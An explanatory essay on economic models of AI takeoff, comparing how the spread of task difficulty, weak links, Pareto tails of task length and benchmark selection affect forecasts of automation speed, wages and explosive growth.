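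There is little evidence for that fraction. Epoch AI drew on forecasts that AI might automate substantially more work over the following decade, and it expected training runs to grow by five orders of magnitude in that time. If the rise begins after those five orders, about six remain. The low end of the recommended range, 0.4, is based on the assumption that two orders might be enough to take AI from insignificance to automating half the economy. The high end, 0.8, applies if the rise begins after only two more orders.

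An advantage of setting the gap as a fraction of the remaining distance is that the gap can never exceed that distance. It automatically shrinks to four orders of magnitude if a user lowers the requirement for full automation to 10³³ FLOP, and grows to more than eight if the user raises it to 10⁴¹. Davidson had to impose a similar link by discarding combinations of inputs that conflicted with what AI could already do.

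Changing the fraction alone moves the start of the rise and leaves the end where it was.

| Fraction | Gap in orders of magnitude | Rise begins at | Tasks added per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.3 | 10^32.2 FLOP | 21% |
| 0.55 | 5.9 | 10^30.6 FLOP | 15% |
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 10^27.9 FLOP | 10% |

A smaller gap therefore means a longer wait followed by faster automation. However, the straight line rules out bunching anywhere along the rise. The flat stretch before the rise is also a strong assumption, because by default AI would gain almost five orders of magnitude without becoming able to do any new task. Running models for longer could substitute for up to two and a half of those orders.

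Epoch AI points out that *GATE* could use any other curve, but very steep ones cause trouble. The software searches for the best investment path by making small adjustments, and a gap below the recommended range can make automation too "jumpy" for this to work well. Even with full automation at 10³³ FLOP, the easiest setting in the recommended range, the smallest recommended gap is nearly three orders of magnitude. Users who want to study a gap of one order of magnitude, which Davidson considered possible, have to go outside that range.

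Investors also respond differently in the two models. Davidson's investors start to react when AI can do about 6% of tasks. In *GATE*, a single imaginary planner makes every investment decision to maximise people's long-run wellbeing, and normally knows the whole curve in advance. This planner can start building data centres during the flat stretch because it knows that the rise is coming. A late bunch would therefore surprise the planner much less than it would surprise investors in the real world.

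An optional setting removes this foresight. The planner then considers several curves that start out identical, but one leads to full automation and the others level off below it. The planner can rule out a curve only after AI passes the point where that curve would have levelled off, and until then it may invest less or later. This seems closer to the position of real investors, who can see how many tasks AI has mastered so far but not how the remaining ones are spread out. The setting still covers only part of the uncertainty, because the curves differ in where automation stops but not in whether the tasks bunch early or late.

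### What the curve does to wages and growth

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study how different curves would affect the economy. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to interpret as the computing power a machine needs to carry out the task. Davidson's thresholds instead refer to the computing power needed to train the AI. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines can do every task below a frontier that moves up the ranking at a constant exponential rate.

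In this model, AI doesn't speed up the frontier, so the time between two milestones is always the distance between them divided by the frontier's speed, as in the rows without AI's help in the three-curve example. The paper compares four scenarios.

| Scenario | How tasks are spread out | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | AI takes over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never runs out | Output grows about 2% a year, and wages almost keep pace |
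| Baseline AGI | Evenly, with full automation after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation; growth reaches 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Evenly, with full automation after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years; the same high growth comes sooner |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within reach, the others in an endless tail | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

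AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every task people can do. The simulations start with machines doing 61% of tasks, a figure Korinek and Suh chose so that workers would initially receive 66% of income. The share of tasks done by machines then rises by about two percentage points a year in the baseline scenario and about eight in the aggressive one.

In the two AGI scenarios, the gap is the distance from today's frontier to the most complex human task. It is four times as wide in the baseline scenario as in the aggressive one. The difference matters for wages because automation has two opposing effects. It raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks. The first effect can outweigh the second as long as machines are plentiful and workers are scarce. Wages collapse once too few tasks are left that only people can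 do.

That point depends on how much capital (machines, buildings and equipment) the economy has for each worker:

critical automated share = capital per worker ÷ (1 + capital per worker)

Capital is measured so that one unit does as much of an automated task as one worker. The simulations start with 4.6 units per worker, so the critical share is 4.6/5.6, or 82%. Once automation passes that share, some people have to compete directly with machines, and a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. Building more machines raises the critical share, but that takes time.

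In the aggressive scenario, automation passes 82% in less than three years, before the economy has built much more capital. The baseline scenario takes about 11 years to reach the same share, which gives the economy time to build more capital and so raise the critical share. A narrower gap therefore makes wages collapse sooner, and probably at a lower level of automation.

The gap has no effect on how fast the economy eventually grows. The long-run growth rate is

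(output per unit of capital − impatience − depreciation) ÷ aversion to uneven consumption

With the paper's values, this is (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10)/2, or 18% a year. The formula does not include the spread of tasks, so the curve only determines how soon growth reaches that rate. Someone who thinks 18% is absurd has reason to question the assumption that each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, not the assumption about bunching.

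The business-as-usual scenario has no last task, so it has no gap between 20% and 100% automation. The speed of takeoff depends instead on the share of the remaining tasks that AI takes over each year. At 1% a year, going from 20% to 90% automation would take about 208 years. At 9% a year, it would take 23 years.

Faster automation raises wage growth up to a point. With the paper's parameter values, long-run wage growth is twice the rate of automation until that rate reaches 9% a year, when wages grow by 18% a year. Beyond that, the economy can't build machines quickly enough, and wage growth falls. At 15% automation a year, wages grow by only 6%, and above 18% they stop growing.

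These results assume that the economy can produce more of everything except workers. When Korinek and Suh add something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, the outlook for wages gets much worse, and even a gradual curve doesn't guarantee that they keep rising. If the fixed resource accounts for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and workers stop being scarce after 25 years.

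In both the bout of automation and the early bunch, AI quickly automates many tasks and leaves a group of much harder ones. In the bout, workers eventually recover because the hard tasks remain unautomated long enough for the economy to build more machines and make labour scarce again. In the early bunch, AI speeds up research so much that it crosses the last three orders of magnitude in a few months, which would leave workers almost no time to benefit. The same spread of tasks could therefore lead to a temporary or permanent collapse in wages, depending on how much AI helps with its own development.

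### Milestones in AI research

The AI Futures Project took a different approach in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Instead of a share of all tasks, it tracks two skills that AI needs for research on its own software. One is coding. The other is "research taste", which means being good at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The main milestones are as follows:

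1. An Automated Coder can replace all the people who write code for a leading AI project.
2. A Superhuman AI Researcher also has the research taste of the best human researcher, so the project no longer needs human researchers.
3. An AI that dominates top human experts is at least as good as they are at virtually all cognitive tasks.
4. An artificial superintelligence is further above the best people than they are above the typical professional. The distance is twice as great, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

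The distances between these milestones correspond to the gap, and the model calculates them instead of using a single number entered by the user. Three things determine the time from the first milestone to the second: how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste already is when it finishes automating coding, and how quickly that taste improves. The speedup depends largely on whether the project has enough computing power to run all the experiments it could now program.

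If AI's research taste is already close to that of the best researchers, AI reaches the two milestones at almost the same time. If its taste is poor, there could be a long period in which code costs almost nothing but people still have to decide which experiments are worth running. Coding and taste may be two separate bunches of tasks, and the model is mainly about how far apart they are in difficulty.

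The effort needed to find new ideas becomes more important after AI takes over all the research. In some simulations, AI goes from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, progress stalls and AI reaches superintelligence only after the project gets more computing power.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, ran it with his own estimates of the inputs. The model gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year and a 43% chance of less than three years. He then raised these to 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI's help with chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

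Lifland's period starts later than Davidson's takeoff and ends well beyond full automation, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Davidson's median.

The project's previous model, made for its *AI 2027* scenario, shows how much the path between two fixed points can matter in practice. That model estimated takeoff by taking the time people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next and shortening it according to how much AI would speed up their work. To forecast the first milestone, a "superhuman coder" similar to the Automated Coder, it also needed an estimate of how much weaker AI would help. It assumed that AI halfway to that milestone in orders of magnitude would provide half of the final speedup on a logarithmic scale, so if a superhuman coder made research nine times as fast, AI at the halfway point would make it three times as fast.

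The *AI Futures Model* assumes much less help from these intermediate systems. It also allows for software progress becoming harder, which its predecessor didn't do properly. Together, these changes pushed the central forecast for a superhuman coder about two years later, out of a total shift of about five. About half of the difference in the intermediate speedups came from a bug in the old model, and the rest came from a different choice of curve. That choice was a judgement about systems that didn't yet exist, like Davidson's method of filling in the curve between 20% and 100%.

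In Davidson's model, a narrower gap makes takeoff faster but full automation later if the endpoint stays fixed. In the newer *AI Futures Model*, by contrast, fast takeoffs tend to go with early automation of coding. This is partly because some inputs make AI more helpful both before and after that milestone. The modellers also assume that if coding ability improves quickly, research taste probably does too.

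Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, isn't sure that this relationship is right. If AI takes many more years to automate coding, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then, and the remaining milestones might follow extremely quickly. He also trusts the model less on takeoff than on dates, and expected that during 2026 disagreements about how to model takeoff would matter more than new evidence about any of the inputs.

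## When the last tasks are much the hardest

Davidson drew his automation curve so that it gets steeper towards the end. It is at least as plausible that the curve flattens, because AI masters most tasks fairly easily and each further step towards automating 100% of tasks takes more extra capability than the step before. Economists have long argued that a few hard-to-automate tasks could keep growth slow, however good machines become at everything else.

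### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) apply an idea from the economist William Baumol in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. When productivity rises quickly in one part of the economy, its products become cheap, and people spend a growing share of their money on whatever hasn't improved. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, the economy can keep growing at a steady rate even when machines do nearly all the work.

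Jones and Tonetti put numbers on this. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With σ at one-half, infinitely productive software development would raise GDP by only 2%. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at about a third of GDP. Infinite productivity there would raise GDP by 50% with σ at one-half, and by less than 20% with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer.

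These figures are low partly because nobody changes jobs in the calculation. If the freed workers and equipment moved to the other two-thirds of the work, the gain with σ at 0.3 would be nearly 80%.

Weak links limit research in the same way. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates that when a laboratory's machines get slightly better at the tasks they already do, the gain in the speed of progress depends on machines' share of the research budget. If machines take up 30% of the budget, making them 10% more productive speeds up progress by about 3%. The effect fades as machines improve, because a growing part of the budget goes to the people doing everything else.

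Whether machines eventually do even the hardest tasks hardly affects growth for decades, though it matters greatly in the long run. Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities: machines eventually do every task, people always keep 3% of tasks, or people's share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. The three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines take over the last task and falls to a very low rate if they never do.

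In a faster version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. (An infinite result means that the model has stopped describing a real economy, not that anyone expects infinite income.)

The case in which people's share shrinks forever is the most informative, because it has no last task. Once the split of income between workers and owners of machines has settled, growth in output per person is roughly

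people's own improvement + (rate at which people's share of tasks shrinks ÷ (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti estimate that people's share of tasks in American private business fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, or about 1.7% a year. If people improve by 0.5% a year, the formula gives growth of about 3%. For growth of 30%, people's share would have to shrink by about a fifth every year. So growth with a long tail can be slow or explosive, depending on how fast AI moves along the tail.

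Charles Jones argues that the large gains will come late, because faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to his work, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario it discusses. The blogger's main reason is that automation will happen earlier than Jones allows for.

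### What the last tasks are worth

If a few tasks hold back the whole economy, automating them is extremely valuable. Erdil and Besiroglu make this point with the formula for Davidson's maximum boost, the gain from unlimited AI labour. In terms of σ, unlimited AI labour multiplies output by 1/(1 − f)^(1/(1 − σ)).

| Tasks left to people | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.5) | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.3) |
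|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 25 | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 27 |
| 5% | 400 | 72 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 720 |

With σ at 0.5, automating the first half of all tasks adds three times the original output. Going from 90% to 95% automation involves a tenth as many tasks but adds 300 times the original output. Even if those tasks are much harder, developers would have a strong reason to keep working on them.

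The size of the gain depends heavily on σ. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for how easily machines substitute for labour in the American economy. They accept that a much lower value could prevent a massive increase in output, and Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 is that low. Yet a 27-fold increase at 90% automation would still transform the economy.

A better objection is that AI labour will be limited. If AI did at most nine times as much of each task as people do now, even full automation would raise output no more than tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers. People might also remain cheaper than AI at a quarter of all tasks, which would limit the gain to 16-fold if σ is 0.5.

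The other problem is time, because if a hundredfold increase in output took more than about 18 years, average growth would stay below 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that long delays are possible, and they consider this argument for explosive growth weaker than their others. They are right that the last tasks can be valuable enough to make up for their difficulty, but whether they are depends on how quickly difficulty rises from one to the next.

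### A tail with no end

Tadepalli estimates this for AI research by combining METR's time horizons with data on how long tasks take people. He makes four assumptions:

1. The difficulty of a research task is the time it takes a human expert.
2. An AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no task that is longer.
3. Tasks count in proportion to the hours they take, so an eight-hour task counts as much as eight one-hour tasks.
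4. Above a certain length, tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which very long tasks are rare but much less rare than on a bell curve.

Because people do all the tasks longer than the horizon h, their share of the work is

1 − f = c × h^(−k)

The constant c sets the starting level, and the tail index k sets how quickly the tail thins out. A smaller k means a longer tail. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies people's share by 2^(−k). Tadepalli's central estimate of k is 1.31, so each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work.

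If AI starts at 20% automation, successive doublings take it to 68%, 87%, 95%, 98% and 99%. Each doubling adds less than the one before. Going from 20% to 30% takes about a seventh of a doubling, going from 80% to 90% takes three-quarters of one, and going from 90% to 99% takes two and a half doublings.

As in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, there is no last task, so the gap to 100% has no finite value. One has to stop short of the end, for example at 99%, when people's share has fallen from 80% to 1%:

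doublings needed = log₂(80 ÷ 1) ÷ k = 6.32 ÷ k

In METR's data, the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The table below uses that pace and the range of k that Tadepalli considers.

| Tail index k | Remaining work automated per doubling | Doublings from 20% to 99% | Years from 20% to 90% | Years from 90% to 99% | Years from 20% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 30% | 12.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
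| 1.31 | 60% | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 1.87 | 73% | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The last nine percentage points take at least as long as the 70 before them. Even so, all three takeoffs are fast, because the horizon has been growing quickly. These times assume that the horizon keeps doubling at the same pace and that AI's growing help doesn't speed it up.

The distances can be roughly converted into effective compute to compare them with Davidson's gap. Tadepalli cites estimates that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and that algorithmic progress adds a factor of about 3.6. Together they make effective compute grow about 16-fold a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. At that rate, going from 20% to 99% of tasks takes about two orders of magnitude of effective compute if k is 1.31, and more than five if k is 0.52. Davidson's four orders of magnitude would take AI to about 99.98% in the central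 case. A curve that never reaches 100% can therefore imply a faster takeoff than one that does, if what matters is reaching 99% and not completing the last few tasks.

### Can progress outrun the tail?

AI could get through an endless tail of harder tasks in a finite time if each stretch took sufficiently less time than the one before. In Tadepalli's data, each doubling of cumulative research has produced about one doubling of the horizon through better software. Each doubling of the horizon therefore requires about twice as much new research as the previous one, and takes less time only if research has become more than about twice as fast.

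With k at 1.31, each doubling leaves people with 40% of the work they had before, so the minimum boost is 2.5. If AI keeps up on the automated tasks, each doubling therefore takes at most 80% as long as the one before, and even an endless series of doublings would take at most five times as long as the first.

The condition "if AI keeps up" matters because Tadepalli holds the number of researchers and the stock of chips fixed, which puts two limits on research output. The first is the number of researchers times the maximum boost, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. The second is the combined labour of all the researchers and all the AI copies the chips can run, however many tasks AI can do. Learning more tasks spreads those copies more thinly, and their total labour grows only if AI becomes more efficient.

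Progress accelerates without limit only if both ceilings rise quickly enough to overcome diminishing returns. In symbols:

- **Efficiency condition:** λη > β
- **Capability condition:** λμ > (1 − σ)β

When AI technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and people's share of tasks shrinks by μ%. The parameter β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work.

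The capability condition already includes the effect of the tail, because μ is proportional to k. People's share of tasks must keep shrinking fast enough, but AI doesn't have to reach 100%. The share can shrink more slowly if tasks are easier to substitute for one another, which means σ is closer to one.

Nobody can measure "AI technology" directly, so Tadepalli rewrites both conditions as ratios of growth rates that researchers can estimate. Each ratio has to exceed one:

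efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

capability returns = (k × s × growth of time horizon) ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

The factor s is the share of horizon growth that comes from better software. Growth from larger training runs doesn't count, because the model describes what would happen with no additional chips.

### The calibration

Tadepalli uses staff numbers at leading AI companies to measure research effort, which has grown by 86% a year. These rates are continuously compounded, so 86% means slightly more than doubling. Efficiency has grown by 92% a year, so efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of total research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep progress going.

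The time horizon has grown by 193% a year, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. With σ at 0.61, capability returns are

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 with unrounded inputs. Each doubling of total research cuts people's share of tasks by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling they impose about 11-fold.

All six inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times.

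| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Cases above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

In 37% of cases, AI learned new tasks fast enough but didn't become efficient fast enough. The reverse happened in only 7%, and in another 7% it did neither fast enough. Both conditions held in the remaining 49%, but Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, which is poor.

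The rate of efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself. This rate is based on four estimates ranging from 9% to 117% a year, with half the weight on the highest, which comes from the falling price of running openly available models. The tail index accounts for only about 2% of the uncertainty.

The length of the tail can still matter despite that 2%. In Tadepalli's formula, with the other inputs at their central values, the capability condition holds for every k from 0.52 to 1.87 and fails only if k falls below about 0.38. Changing k therefore makes a difference mainly when some other input is also unfavourable.

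| Change to the central case | Capability returns |
|---|---|
| None | 3.45 |
| Horizon doubles every 196 days, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025 | 2.3 |
| Longer tail (k = 0.52) | 1.4 |
| No substitution between tasks (σ = 0) | 1.3 |
| Longer tail and slower horizon growth | 0.9 |
| Longer tail and no substitution | 0.5 |

The tail can stop the acceleration if two of these changes happen together. Neither combination is far-fetched, especially since nobody has measured σ for research tasks. Tadepalli takes his central value for σ from *GATE* and varies it from 0 to 0.83.

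The model also leaves out some important parts of AI research. It includes chips only as a way to run automated researchers, but companies also need them for experiments, and a shortage could stop an explosion even if both conditions hold. The model would also treat an AI that chose research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model therefore can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which the AI Futures Project considers important.

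### Acceleration without infinity

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in people or chips, from an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. In Tadepalli's model, they occur together because the same two conditions produce both.

It probably wouldn't disappear in reality. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that models of this kind leave out what he calls the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI to its improved successor. If the generation time has a fixed minimum, AI can improve only a limited number of times before any given date, so capabilities can't become infinite by then, however large each improvement is. They could still grow faster than exponentially.

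Long training runs could impose such a minimum. They can take three months or more, though developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly without starting again (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). A minimum would affect the length of takeoff most near the end. Going from 20% to 99% takes fewer than five doublings of the horizon in the central case, which a few generations of AI might achieve. An endless series of ever-shorter doublings is much less realistic.

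### When chips and the economy grow too

Assuming a fixed number of chips makes sense for an explosion that lasts months, but over several years a growing economy would pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this. Discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns.

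In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. This result is little evidence about the hardest tasks in software research, because the simulation assumes that AI can already do them. But it does show that automating software research could set off explosive growth while people still do most of the work in other sectors.

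Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. This agrees with Tadepalli's capability condition and with the growth formula from Jones and Tonetti's model. In all three, growth can keep accelerating even if people always do some essential work, provided their share of the work shrinks quickly.

The pace required is high by historical standards. At Tadepalli's central values, people's share of AI research shrinks by 92% a year, or by 69% from better software alone. In Jones and Tonetti's data for American business, the comparable share shrank by 1.7% a year. Both sides could be right if weak links stop holding back AI research within a few years but hold back nursing or construction for decades. Chan and colleagues say that the evidence that fast automation can overcome bottlenecks is indirect, and that nobody has data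 on which research tasks will stay hard.

### How good is the evidence for the tail?

Tadepalli's estimate of k comes from 96 of METR's tasks that people completed under timed conditions. Only 15 of these took more than four hours, the point where he starts the Pareto tail, and none took more than 18.5. Under his formula, people would still do only 1% of AI research once the horizon reached about 107 hours, which is less than three working weeks, even though many research projects take months.

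The best defence of METR's collection is that a long project consists of many shorter tasks, which an AI could do one at a time. But somebody has to decide how to divide the project, notice when the plan is failing and judge whether the results fit together. If that work can't itself be divided into shorter tasks, the collection is missing the hard tasks that matter most.

The estimates of k are another sign that the longest tasks may be missing from METR's data. In a true Pareto tail, k would be the same wherever one started measuring, but here it is 0.52 for tasks above one hour, 0.73 above two hours and 1.31 above four. The tail seems to thin out faster as tasks get longer, as one would expect if the longest ones were absent.

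Another check compares the Pareto index for the number of tasks with the index for hours. Long tasks contain more hours, so in a true Pareto tail the index for hours is exactly one lower. For METR's tasks above four hours, the index for the number of tasks is 1.74, so the index for hours should be 0.74, but Tadepalli's direct estimate is 1.31. A sample with too few very long tasks, whether by design or by chance, would produce this mismatch.

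The highest value in his range, 1.87, has a similar problem. It comes from 246 software issues that experienced developers worked on in their own projects. The researchers asked for issues that would take at most two hours, so the sample contains few long tasks.

A third collection, GDPval, covers 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, and the longest task took 605 hours. Tadepalli obtains an index of 1.34 from its published figures, but this is an index for the number of tasks, and he warns that it isn't directly comparable with 1.31. Subtracting one to get the index for hours gives only 0.34.

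| Tail index by hours | Capability returns | Years from 20% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.31 (Tadepalli's central estimate) | 3.45 | 1.7 |
| 0.74 (implied by METR's task numbers) | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.34 (implied by GDPval's task numbers) | 0.9 | 6.7 |

The last row is weak evidence because it depends heavily on a single 605-hour task, and because GDPval covers ordinary professional work, not AI research. But it lies outside the range that Tadepalli tested and just below the point where the capability condition fails. The true tail is probably longer than in his central estimate, and his finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is less secure than the 85% figure implies.

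The assumption of a single threshold is another weakness, because real AI systems' success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. It is fairly harmless for Tadepalli's purposes, since his conditions depend only on how fast the horizon grows. A stricter standard, such as 80% success instead of 50%, gives a shorter horizon, but METR found that both horizons doubled at the same pace.

A more serious possibility is that some tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to their length, and in some kinds of work length is a poor guide to whether AI succeeds. If 5% of research hours went to such tasks and AI never learned to do them, longer horizons would reduce people's share to 5% and no further, so progress couldn't accelerate forever. But with σ at 0.61, research could still become about 2,000 times as productive before the remaining tasks stopped further gains, or 20 times with no substitution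 between tasks. An enormous temporary acceleration would still be possible if there were enough chips.

AI might also learn these tasks, but more slowly. Suppose the horizon doubles every 131 days for most research and every two years for a small part of it, such as choosing which problems to work on. The small part hardly matters at first, but eventually it makes up nearly all the work left to people, and its slower pace determines how fast their share shrinks. Capability returns then fall from 3.45 to about 0.6, and the acceleration dies out, even though the average horizon looked excellent for years.

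Figures from one company, Anthropic, suggest that METR's tasks are easier to automate than research as a whole. Tasks of up to eight hours make up 63% of the hours in the collection that Tadepalli uses, and Chan and colleagues report that the best AI systems can complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. Yet they also report that in August 2026, AI did only 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with no more than high-level supervision.

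That share had been 1% in March, so the work left to people fell from 99% to 74% in five months. If people's share kept shrinking at that rate, it would halve every year instead of falling by 92%, and capability returns would be just under one. The comparison is rough, because doing work under light supervision is a different standard from passing a test, and we can infer little about the hardest tasks from five months of progress on the easier ones.

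## What recent measurements say about the spread of task difficulty

To test directly whether tasks bunch together in difficulty, researchers would draw a representative sample of the tasks people are paid to do, weight each one by pay, and record what share AI could readily perform at several levels of effective compute. Each level would give one point on the automation curve.

No one has such data for the whole economy, but Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes collecting something similar for AI research. It divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement. Repeating the ratings would show how the automated fraction changes over time.

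The ratings are subjective, and the result also depends on how finely one divides the work. Suppose AI can write the code for an experiment but can't decide which experiment to run. A list that combines these into "do experiments" contains only one hard task, so coarse lists hide some of the spread in difficulty. Epoch AI tried to avoid this by splitting any task whose parts AI seemed likely to automate at very different times.

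### Why benchmarks exaggerate bunching

Most measurements of AI come from benchmarks. An early version of METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), points out that benchmark makers often select tasks that current models struggle with. The makers of HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, tested problems on the best language models of the day and removed the ones the models could solve.

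Benchmarks make progress look more sudden than it is when they include only tasks just beyond AI's current ability. Suppose the tasks in some field are spread evenly over eight orders of magnitude of effective compute, and AI can already do those in the first three. Someone making a benchmark leaves out the tasks AI can already do and those that look hopeless, which leaves the tasks in the next one and a half orders of magnitude. As AI improves across that range, its benchmark score rises from 0% to 100%, while the share of the field's tasks it can do rises only from 38% to 56%.

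Benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, because researchers want to grade them quickly and often. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives the example of GDPval, which collects professional tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, yet AI's effects on the economy remained muted. Slow adoption could explain part of that. But if the benchmark also leaves out the messier parts of each job, it omits the hardest tasks, and the remaining ones look closer together in difficulty than the full range of tasks in those jobs.

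### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested AI on a much broader sample. They contrast two patterns of progress. In a "crashing wave", AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow set of tasks, then does the same with the next set. In a "rising tide", success rates climb gradually across a wide range of tasks at the same time.

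The sample comes from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks they involve. The researchers proceeded in four steps:

1. They had GPT-4 screen 18,786 tasks and kept the 11,768 for which it estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time.
2. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of each task, including all the information needed to do it.
3. Five AI models answered each example in at most 700 words. They came from a pool of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.
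4. Someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them.

The results published in July 2026 cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. A rating of 7 or more means that a manager could use the answer without any edits, and AI reached this minimum standard 60% of the time. It matched or beat an average worker 50% of the time and beat one 27% of the time.

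The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person. Most took between one and ten hours, but some took minutes and others more than a week. Mertens and colleagues then fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses:

log-odds of success = constant − 0.27 × log₁₀(task length)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. With a coefficient of 0.27, an AI that succeeds at 60% of three-hour tasks should succeed at 53% of thirty-hour tasks. When the researchers fitted the formula to METR's data, the coefficient was 1.08, which would put the same AI's success rate on thirty-hour tasks at 34%.

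The flat curve doesn't seem to be an accident of the sample. Mertens and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.31 in the preliminary results they published in March, based on about 17,000 ratings. METR's very short tasks don't explain the contrast either, since removing them only lowers METR's coefficient to 0.99. Poor estimates of task length would flatten the curve, but the raters' estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference.

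The tasks' subject matter doesn't explain it either. In computer and mathematical jobs, the occupations closest to METR's tasks, the coefficient was 0.29, almost the same as in the whole sample. Mertens and colleagues suggest the important difference is that METR's tasks have definite right answers, while their own are open-ended.

The format of the test probably matters at least as much. A person might need three days to write a report because finding the facts takes two days, but in this study the AI received the facts with the question. Answers were also limited to 700 words, which is too short for a week's worth of software. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should have hurt AI most on long tasks, and so made the curve steeper, but that applies only if raters marked answers down for being short. The study shows that AI can write an acceptable answer to a question about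 a long task nearly as often as to one about a short task, but not that it can carry out long projects nearly as well as short ones.

### What a flat curve shows about bunching

Mertens and colleagues conclude that automation will be gradual. The best models succeeded at 60% of 90-minute tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and at more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks that take five minutes to 24 hours, success rates rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year. If that trend continues, AI's success rate on most tasks in the sample will reach 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on their length. The researchers regard this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

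However, gradually rising success rates don't necessarily mean that tasks are spread out in difficulty. A 60% success rate could mean that AI does three-fifths of the tasks reliably and always fails at the others, or that it has a 60% chance of success at every task.

If AI always fails at the same tasks, its success rate equals the share of sampled tasks it can automate. If that rate rises by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, going from 20% to 80% would take 6 to 7.5 years. With effective compute growing by about one order of magnitude a year, those milestones would be at least six orders of magnitude apart. That gap is larger than Davidson's central estimate for the full range from 20% to 100%.

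If failures are random, the same data imply tight bunching. Suppose firms automate a task only once AI succeeds at it 90% of the time. On the study's trend, the length of task that AI can complete at any given success rate doubles about every 2.7 months. Nearly all the tasks in the sample take between six minutes and five days, a range of about ten doublings. So AI would pass 90% on the shortest tasks around 2028 and on the longest about two and a quarter years later, around 2030. The share of tasks automated would stay near zero for years and then rise to nearly 100% over that period, even though success rates had been climbing steadily.

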